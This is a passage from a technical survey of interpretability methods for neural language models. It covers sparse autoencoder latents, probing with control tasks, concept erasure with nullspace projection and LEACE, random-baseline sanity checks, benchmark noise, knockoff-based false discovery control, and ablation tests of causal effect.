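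Another option is to group latents that fire together. This works for compact capture, but in a shattered manifold the latents replace one another from input to input, so they rarely fire together. Latents for different concepts can also fire together because the concepts share a topic, and a latent that is almost always on will fire with nearly every other latent.

Bhalla and colleagues try to separate these effects with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

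p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j are associated after controlling for all the others. Couplings should be positive between latents in a compact group and negative between those in a shattered manifold. The method groups latents by the size of the coupling, regardless of sign.

In a comparison of five measures on the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given another separated the groups best. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activation values did not recover the groups. This test was small, with only nine latents. On a full dictionary of 32,768 latents, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for imprecision in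 scientific measurements.

Latents can have strong negative couplings without belonging to the same manifold. For example, latents for French and German text would tend to exclude each other, and grouping them would merge two features that an analyst might want to count separately. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings that doesn't divide clearly into groups. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check whether each proposed group varies in only a few dimensions. They regard the method as a workaround until researchers develop dictionaries whose basic units can be manifolds.

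## Labelled concepts and the number of directions they need

An analyst who knows in advance which concepts matter can start from labels instead of latents. With inputs labelled by grammatical role, for example, the analyst can count how many directions of the activation the concept needs. The count depends heavily on whether the goal is to read the concept or to remove it, and on which labels the analyst supplies.

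### What a successful probe shows

A probe can score well without finding a feature that the model uses. The probe may learn the task itself, using the activation only to recognise the word, or the activation may contain information that later layers do not use.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the first problem. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

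| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. The linear rows show that ten directions are enough to read 45 tags with a loss of only 0.2 percentage points. Ten isn't a measured minimum, though, because Hewitt and Liang tried limits of 2, 4, 10 and 45 and chose among them by selectivity.

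Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words in a given layer. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4). In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random tags. Activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

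A control must preserve any shortcut that a probe might use to predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone partly predicts the label. For its control, the paper shuffled labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the controls' for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

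Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort of learning the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small batch, both train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next batch. They repeat this until the receiver has every label. The message is short if a few examples are enough to learn the concept. (The MDL-SAEs discussed earlier compress the activations instead.)

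On ELMo's word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). Description length reversed the order. Measured by a second method, which also counts the bits for the probe's weights, it was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. On the next layer up, it was 470 kilobits for the random tags and 85 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on the embedding layer, description length gave the right order every time, but accuracy did so only twice.

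Description length measures how easily a probe can learn a concept, not how many directions the concept occupies. It also can't show whether the model uses the information. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, a probe still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

### Removing directions until nothing is left

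Another way to count a concept's directions is to delete them until no linear classifier can detect the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. The analyst trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses from every activation, and trains a new classifier on what remains, repeating until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one direction, so the number of rounds equals the number of directions.

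Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe word vectors, with words labelled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. At first, a linear classifier separated the male-biased and female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

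The way the labels were chosen makes this conclusion doubtful as a count of features. The researchers selected the male-biased and female-biased words by their position along a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so that direction alone separates the two groups by construction. The other directions help a classifier because the groups also differ in other ways, perhaps in topic or style. Deleting these directions too makes sense for removing bias, but the number of rounds then measures everything that correlates with the label in the sample.

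*LEACE* (2023) gives a much smaller number. The paper proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input for every class and can do no better than a constant guess.

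It is therefore enough to remove the directions in which the class averages differ. Let m be the overall average activation, mⱼ the average for class j, and Pⱼ the share of inputs in that class. The covariance between the activation and the label for class j is

Pⱼ (mⱼ − m)

With c classes there are c such vectors. They add up to zero, so at most c − 1 are linearly independent, and removing c − 1 directions is always enough. A yes-or-no concept needs at most one. The LEACE method first rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, removes the subspace correlated with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, this one blocks linear prediction of the labels with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

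The two methods can remove very different numbers of dimensions. With 18 part-of-speech tags on BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, based on the difference between group averages, blocked linear prediction of gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection.

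### Why the counts disagree

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation has two coordinates, both equal to the label y, so h = (y, y). If the first probe reads only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a second probe can still predict y perfectly, which gives a count of two. But every activation lies on a single line, so removing the direction (1, 1) would have erased the label in one step.

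Nullspace projection can remove more directions than necessary even when every probe is the best linear classifier. Suppose a two-dimensional activation averages (1, 1) for "yes" and (−1, −1) for "no", with equally many of each, and independent Gaussian noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier weights the first coordinate four times as heavily, so it uses the direction (4, 1) and is right 87% of the time. Along the remaining direction, (1, −4), the averages for "yes" and "no" still differ, and a new classifier is right about 65% of the time. Nullspace projection therefore takes two rounds and deletes the whole activation, while LEACE removes only one direction.

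With ten coordinates at ten different noise levels, nullspace projection would need ten rounds even with ideal classifiers and unlimited data, although the concept would still be a single yes-or-no shift along one line. The number of rounds in this example depends on the noise around the concept.

The count from LEACE has the opposite weakness, because the labels nearly determine it in advance. Seven weekdays need at most six directions. If the seven average activations lay exactly on a circle in a plane, two would be enough, but small sampling errors would push the measured averages out of the plane and raise the count to six. The 17 dimensions for 18 tags are the maximum that 18 labels allow, so they reveal little about BERT. The rank-limited probe is more informative because it shows how much accuracy each additional direction adds, and the analyst can ignore directions that add almost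 none.

Equalizing the class averages can also leave information about the class. After 35 rounds of nullspace projection on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. Even a linear score can remain informative. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has −1 on 90% of inputs and 9 on the remaining 10%. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing. If the classes are equally common, assigning every value below −0.5 to the second class gives 95% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy at a fixed threshold is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

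These differences matter when researchers use erasure to test whether a model needs a concept. Jiang studied small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting one probe direction from a transformer's first layer reduced its accuracy on this task by almost a third, but a newly fitted probe still recovered the depth perfectly, so the deletion had disrupted the model without removing the information. A negligible drop would also be inconclusive, since the model could be using another copy of the information.

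Jiang then deleted directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. This comparison is necessary because deleting enough of a layer will damage almost any model. In the 128-dimensional models trained on brackets, random deletions began to have a noticeable effect above 32 dimensions.

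The type of deletion also affects the result. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random deletions of the same rank left it at 0.69. A related method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, probably in part because it also damaged other information.

### One direction for truth, or two

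Truth is a yes-or-no concept, so LEACE needs at most one direction for it. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) instead described a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false statements in general. The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. The paper used this to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones.

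A simplified version shows how both counts can be right. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. With perpendicular directions g and s, write the activation as

h = t g + t q s

On affirmative statements, q is 1 and the activation is t(g + s), so a probe trained on them learns the direction g + s. On negated statements, the probe's output is t(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²). If g and s have the same length, the output is always zero. If s is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false and false ones as true.

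In a data set with equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the s terms cancel in the averages, so the averages for true and false statements differ only along g. LEACE would remove g and leave t q s. No linear predictor could then do better than a constant across the whole data set, but a probe trained only on the affirmative statements would separate true from false perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure, in which gender can be hidden across a set of biographies as a whole but still detectable among the nurses. If the analyst labels the four kinds of statement separately, the averages span two directions, and LEACE removes both.

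It is less clear that both directions represent truth. The product t q has the same value for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". It records whether the claim would be true without the "not". A model might well compute this first and then apply the negation, in which case the plane would contain two ordinary features. Under the definition by Engels and colleagues, the plane would count as two features in the balanced data set, because t and t q are statistically independent there. Probing alone can't show whether later layers use them separately. (Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether a model's tendency to refuse requests depends on one direction or several.)

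### Probes and dictionaries on the same labels

A sparse probe can be used to test how many of an SAE's latents are needed to predict a labelled concept. The analyst selects the few latents that best predict the label, fits a classifier to them, and checks how accuracy changes as the number of latents increases from one. If one latent is enough, the SAE has a latent for the concept, but if accuracy keeps rising, several latents may share the concept.

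Suppose a larger dictionary splits a concept into three latents, each of which fires on a different third of the positive examples and never on a negative one. If there are equally many positive and negative examples, one latent classifies 67% of examples correctly, two latents 83%, and all three 100%. A linear probe on the raw activations might need only one direction for the same concept. A low score for a single latent therefore doesn't mean the model represents the concept poorly.

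Sparse probes also undercount when latents fire on related concepts. A latent for French text would predict the label "contains an accented letter" quite well, even if the dictionary had no latent for accents. The result depends on the accuracy the analyst requires and on whether the examples include accented text in other languages.

In the comparison on 113 tasks mentioned earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents gave classifiers no advantage over raw activations. Peng and colleagues note that the result was the same with scarce data, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels. Using Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in synthetic texts. Four methods that don't use SAEs, including logistic regression and prompting a language model, did better than the SAE.

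In both comparisons, the researcher supplies the concept. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that aren't known in advance, such as what makes readers click on a headline. A probe can test whether headlines phrased as questions attract clicks, but somebody has to think of that concept first. An SAE provides a list of candidates. They also mention newer results in which SAEs compare better on known concepts, so they don't rule out using SAEs for those too.

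This weakens one argument for larger dictionaries, since an analyst who only wants to detect 113 concepts that already have labels may not need a dictionary at all. Unlabelled latents could still help an analyst discover new concepts, but a test on familiar labels doesn't measure that.

### Choosing a size for a task

Labels can still help an analyst choose between dictionaries, although the earlier results from Leask and colleagues suggest that no single size is best for every task.

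*SAEBench* found more absorption in larger dictionaries, which matters for anyone who wants a single latent for a general property such as a word's first letter. A dictionary of 65,000 latents may describe the layer more accurately than one of 4,000 and still be worse for this purpose. Matryoshka SAEs were an exception, so the best size also depends on the training method, and an analyst can't choose the number of latents before choosing the method.

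In one medical project, two criteria gave different dictionary sizes. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries for models that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive-care records. Each latent specifies a few clinical variables and the periods in which they matter.

They measured faithfulness by removing the measurements that the dictionary identified as important and recording how much the prediction changed. They also checked whether those measurements matched the ones that SOFA, a standard organ failure score, would mark as severe. When they varied the dictionary size, faithfulness peaked near 640 latents, while agreement with the SOFA labels was highest at 1,280, the size they used in their main experiments.

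Both results are reasonable, because the two measures assess different things. A model might predict death partly from a pattern that SOFA doesn't treat as severe. A faithful dictionary should include this pattern, but including it could lower the dictionary's agreement with the labels. Yeo and colleagues describe SOFA-based severity as a coarse stand-in for clinical reasoning. The agreement was also modest, with AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61 across the five models for the main version of their method, compared with 0.5 for chance. A peak in such a weak signal is weak evidence for preferring 1,280 latents to 640.

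An analyst should therefore decide what the dictionary is for, collect labelled examples of that task, and choose the size that does best on examples not used for training. If several sizes do about equally well, the smallest is easiest to inspect. The analyst should then check the chosen dictionary on a further set of examples, since the best score among many dictionaries is partly luck. A project with two tasks may need a separate dictionary for each.

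The result depends on the mix of labels. Suppose a small dictionary identifies broad concepts such as "bird" with 95% accuracy and narrow ones such as "kingfisher" with 60%, while a large dictionary scores 80% and 90%. The small dictionary has the higher average if fewer than a third of the labels are narrow, and the large one does if more than a third are. Adding a few bird species to the test could therefore change the chosen dictionary size by a factor of ten or more, even though the model stays the same.

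When the goal is to discover unknown concepts, the analyst has no labels for them but may have labels for an outcome. In the headline example, the analyst knows how many clicks each headline received but not which concepts predict clicks. The analyst could choose the dictionary whose latents best predict clicks on new headlines. The best dictionary size might be different for another outcome, such as how often readers share an article.

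## Random controls and false discoveries

When an analyst searches through many dictionaries or directions, the best ones will look good partly by luck. The analyst can measure this by applying the same method to random directions, random networks or shuffled labels. If the method still finds thousands of features in these controls, a large count on a trained model needs other justification.

### Patterns in random directions

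Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran such a control on the final layer of BERT, where each sentence has an activation of 768 numbers. They picked a neuron, found the ten sentences in a data set that activated it most, and had two annotators look for something the ten had in common. The annotators also read the top ten sentences for random directions and sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which kind of set they were reading.

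| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The 14% shows that the annotators weren't seeing patterns everywhere. But neurons did no better than random directions, although the samples are so small that the true difference could be about 20 percentage points either way. There are unlimited random directions, so counting every direction with a recognisable pattern can produce any total. At the rate observed for random directions, a million of them would yield about 820,000 "features" in a layer of 768 neurons.

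This seems to happen because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same region and share a topic. The topic also depends on the data set. For neuron 221, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one data set, sentences beginning with dates in another, and sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases in a third. Across four data sets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

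BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's whole range, which is better evidence than ten extreme examples. They recommend checking any interpretation on several data sets.

### Random networks

A random direction in a trained network can still pick up something the network learned. To control for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which assign each token its initial list of numbers. In a third, they used the model's weights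 from before training. As a noise control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

For 100 latents per SAE, a language model described what each latent responds to, then used the description to judge which marked words in new examples would activate the latent. In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, while those for the noise control scored near chance. The scores of trained and random versions differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

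One possible reason is that the text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input is x = Az, where z lists a few active features and the columns of A are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

Rx = (RA)z

The features and their values are the same, although the directions differ. In toy experiments, random layers with a ReLU also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

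So a random transformer still contains structure for an SAE to find. If every token has a fixed embedding, an SAE can detect from the activations which of tens of thousands of tokens is present. In a model with every weight randomised, one latent in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A description of such a latent can be accurate even though training did not produce the latent.

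Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on one token and log₂ m bits for one that fires equally on m tokens. It increased in later layers of the trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and didn't increase. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

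The control therefore shows that a high average description score isn't evidence of learned features. It doesn't show that the latents of a trained model are unlearned, and Heap and colleagues say so. An analyst also can't count the learned features by subtracting the random model's count from the trained model's. If 80% of latents pass in both models, the difference is zero, but the trained model's latents may still include thousands of concepts that the random model doesn't represent. Tests on known concepts can distinguish the two models, as board reconstruction did for the chess models.

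### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Before that, they tested on artificial data whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. The data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 features were active at once. Every SAE had the correct dictionary size and target L0.

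When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, by contrast, found 99.9% of the features.

In a harder version, some features were active on more than 6% of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all firing, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

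On real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- The frozen decoder has random latent directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each latent's direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Only its threshold and decoder direction are learned.

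The soft-frozen version came from the observation that an ordinarily trained JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its directions had hardly moved by that point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is for the single best latent, and 0.5 is chance. The editing test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

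| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the baselines as nearly tied with trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on the accuracy of latent descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder is close to trained SAEs on probing and far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen encoder does much worse on descriptions, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

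Trained SAEs also usually had a real advantage over the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per score, covering three layers in two models, with three training runs for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 significant differences per score. The baselines come surprisingly close, but "match" overstates most of these results.

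A further problem with the editing score is that changing nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. On the other two layers tested, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie there mostly means that neither SAE could edit the model. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on layer 12 isn't much better than the score for changing nothing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction being close enough to reach a given feature's direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a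 lot of room for learning. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which is stronger evidence for their argument than the main comparison.

They also considered the objection that an SAE might learn features collectively, with each feature spread across several latents. When the probe could use five latents, the best baseline was still only 3 to 8% behind the trained SAE. But on layer 12 the gap was wider than with one latent, which gives the objection some support.

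### A score that doesn't discriminate

Suppose 90% of latents that match a feature pass some test, and so do 87% of latents that don't. If a latent had a 50% chance of matching a feature before the test, passing raises that chance to only 51%. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that the latent matches a feature, but it is no reason to lower the estimate either. To conclude that features are absent, an analyst would need a test that latents usually pass if they match a feature and usually fail if they don't.

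Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs, but they go further in one place. They infer that TopK's success at finding the true features was an artefact of the artificial data, because partly frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma. This doesn't follow, because if the scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to learn the right directions on Gemma. TopK again recovered features best on the more realistic artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*.

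### How large a difference must be

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin) measured the chance variation in these scores by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

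| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Removing a misleading correlation by deleting 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one concept but not related ones by deleting 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

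The comparison with frozen SAEs used the five probing data sets. If similar noise affected it, the probing gap of 0.03 would be too small to interpret from single runs, while the 0.03 gap on descriptions would indicate a small but real advantage for the trained SAE. The editing gap of 0.01 exceeds the threshold in the table, but that threshold covers only repeated tests of one SAE. Editing scores for separately trained SAEs had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.01 is not evidence of a difference.

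Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant won for each seed. If an analyst tested each variant only once on those scores, their choice would depend mostly on the seed. The same could happen when comparing dictionary sizes.

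The last two tests in the table have worse problems, and Chanin recommends against using either. When they delete 500 latents, both give lower scores as an SAE trains for longer. On artificial data with known features, the score for removing a misleading correlation had a rank correlation of +0.65 with latent quality when the test deleted 10 latents, and −0.64 when it deleted 500. The other test's score tracked quality better on features that the SAEs were too small to learn than on features they could learn.

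A perfectly repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. Probing tracked the quality of the latents on the artificial data, though it was poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones. Chanin couldn't check descriptions or editing on artificial data, because descriptions need real text and editing needs a real model. A frozen SAE also came closest to a trained one on these two scores.

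### Thousands of tests at once

The frozen encoder can reach 0.64 on single-latent probing partly because the test selects the best of 73,728 latents. A random direction in that layer typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to the direction that separates two classes, but the best of 73,728 will have about 0.09. That relationship is weak but real, so it holds on new examples. When the sample is limited, searching a large dictionary also turns up chance correlations that don't hold on new examples.

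Suppose an analyst tests 16,384 latents for a relationship with sentence sentiment, and none is related to it. At the 5% significance level, about 819 will pass by chance. With 65,536 such latents, about 3,277 will pass, so the number of "sentiment latents" grows with the dictionary even though the model is the same.

If another 200 latents are related to sentiment and the test detects 80% of them, the analyst reports 160 true discoveries and 819 false ones, so 84% of the list is wrong. Dividing the 5% level by 16,384 would keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% but would miss many weaker relationships. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among those reported.

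### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs, a method for controlling this rate, to an SAE for Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The SAE has 32,768 latents, but the method needs a reliable estimate of how they vary together, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation.

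Each latent gets a knockoff, an artificial variable generated without using the labels. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but it is related to sentiment only through the real latents.

Let X be the table of latent values, with one row per sentence, one column per latent, and the average of each column subtracted. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latents. The knockoffs are

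X̃ = X(I − sΣ⁻¹) + ULᵀ, where LLᵀ = 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹

U is a table of fresh Gaussian noise, and the number s controls how far each knockoff differs from its original. For a single latent with variance 1, this reduces to

x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) u

The knockoff then also has variance 1, and its correlation with the original is 1 − s. A larger s makes the two easier to tell apart, but s can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If two latents with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, that eigenvalue is at most 0.1, so s is at most 0.2 and each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. Enkhbayar uses one s for all 512 latents, so a single pair of near-duplicates can weaken the test for every other latent.

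The next step fits one classifier to all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Each latent's statistic compares the size of its coefficient with that of its knockoff:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A latent related to sentiment should usually have a larger coefficient than its knockoff, giving a positive W. For an unrelated latent, the two are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many unrelated latents have W above t. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

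(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate, which Enkhbayar set at 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents reached it. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar interprets this as at most 10% false positives among the 129. The method guarantees only that the false share would average at most 10% over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so any one list could have a higher share. Enkhbayar also suggests that the latents with the most negative W capture misleading patterns, but unrelated latents should also produce some negative values under this method.

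The 383 rejected latents aren't necessarily noise, although the paper concludes that they are. A latent for French text could match a feature perfectly and have no relationship with sentiment. Knockoffs also test whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, so two exact copies of a sentiment latent would both count as unrelated to the label. The 129 can't be a count of all the sentiment latents in the dictionary, because 32,256 latents were never tested.

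The guarantee also depends on knowing the distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximates with a Gaussian. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality. SAE latents are usually far from Gaussian. One of the selected latents is zero 95% of the time and never negative, while its Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The latent and its knockoff aren't interchangeable, so an unrelated latent may no longer be equally likely to have a positive or negative W.

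Shuffling the sentiment labels and repeating the procedure would test how much this matters. Every discovery made with shuffled labels is false, so if the approximation is good enough, at most about one run in ten should select any latents.

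## Interventions and decompositions of the computation

Knockoffs test whether a latent carries information about a label, but they don't show whether the model uses the latent. To test that, researchers change the activation and see how the output changes. Ablation sets a latent to zero or to an average value. Patching, as in the experiments on circles of weekdays, replaces part of the activation. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction.

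A latent is causally inert if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. An analyst could ablate latents one at a time and count those that aren't inert, but the count depends on the cutoff below which the analyst ignores changes. Suppose ablating the most influential latent changes the log-probability of an answer by 1, ablating the second changes it by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. Ignoring changes below 0.01 gives a count of 100 latents, while ignoring those below 0.001 gives 1,000.

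Ablating latents one at a time can also miss those that can substitute for each other. Suppose a later neuron computes min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both latents have the value 1. Removing either one leaves the neuron at 1, so both look inert, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating pairs would reveal this, but a large dictionary has too many pairs to test every one.

### Activity as a guide to effect

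To save time, analysts often begin with a shortlist of latents whose activity correlates with the behaviour of interest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that such a shortlist can poorly predict the effects of interventions. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language that people in Turkey commonly speak. They had used a statistical importance score to select 39 latents for this type of question. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked latent altered the activation four times as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

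A layer with two coordinates shows why this can happen. Suppose both coordinates always have the same value, h = (x, x), and the model's output is the second one. The first coordinate then correlates perfectly with the output, but steering it has no effect. No statistic based on natural inputs can reveal which coordinate determines the output, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on what the later layers might compute, activations and outputs can't determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction in which it doesn't naturally vary.

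The missing information is in the model's gradient. If F is the output and Δ(h) is the change that an intervention makes to activation h, the average effect is approximately

E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient ∇F. Across four language models, the gradient-based estimate correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of the cases where the output changed. Linear probes predicted the direction correctly in 17 to 35% of these cases. They did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and they predicted zero for any latent that fired only on tokens outside their input.

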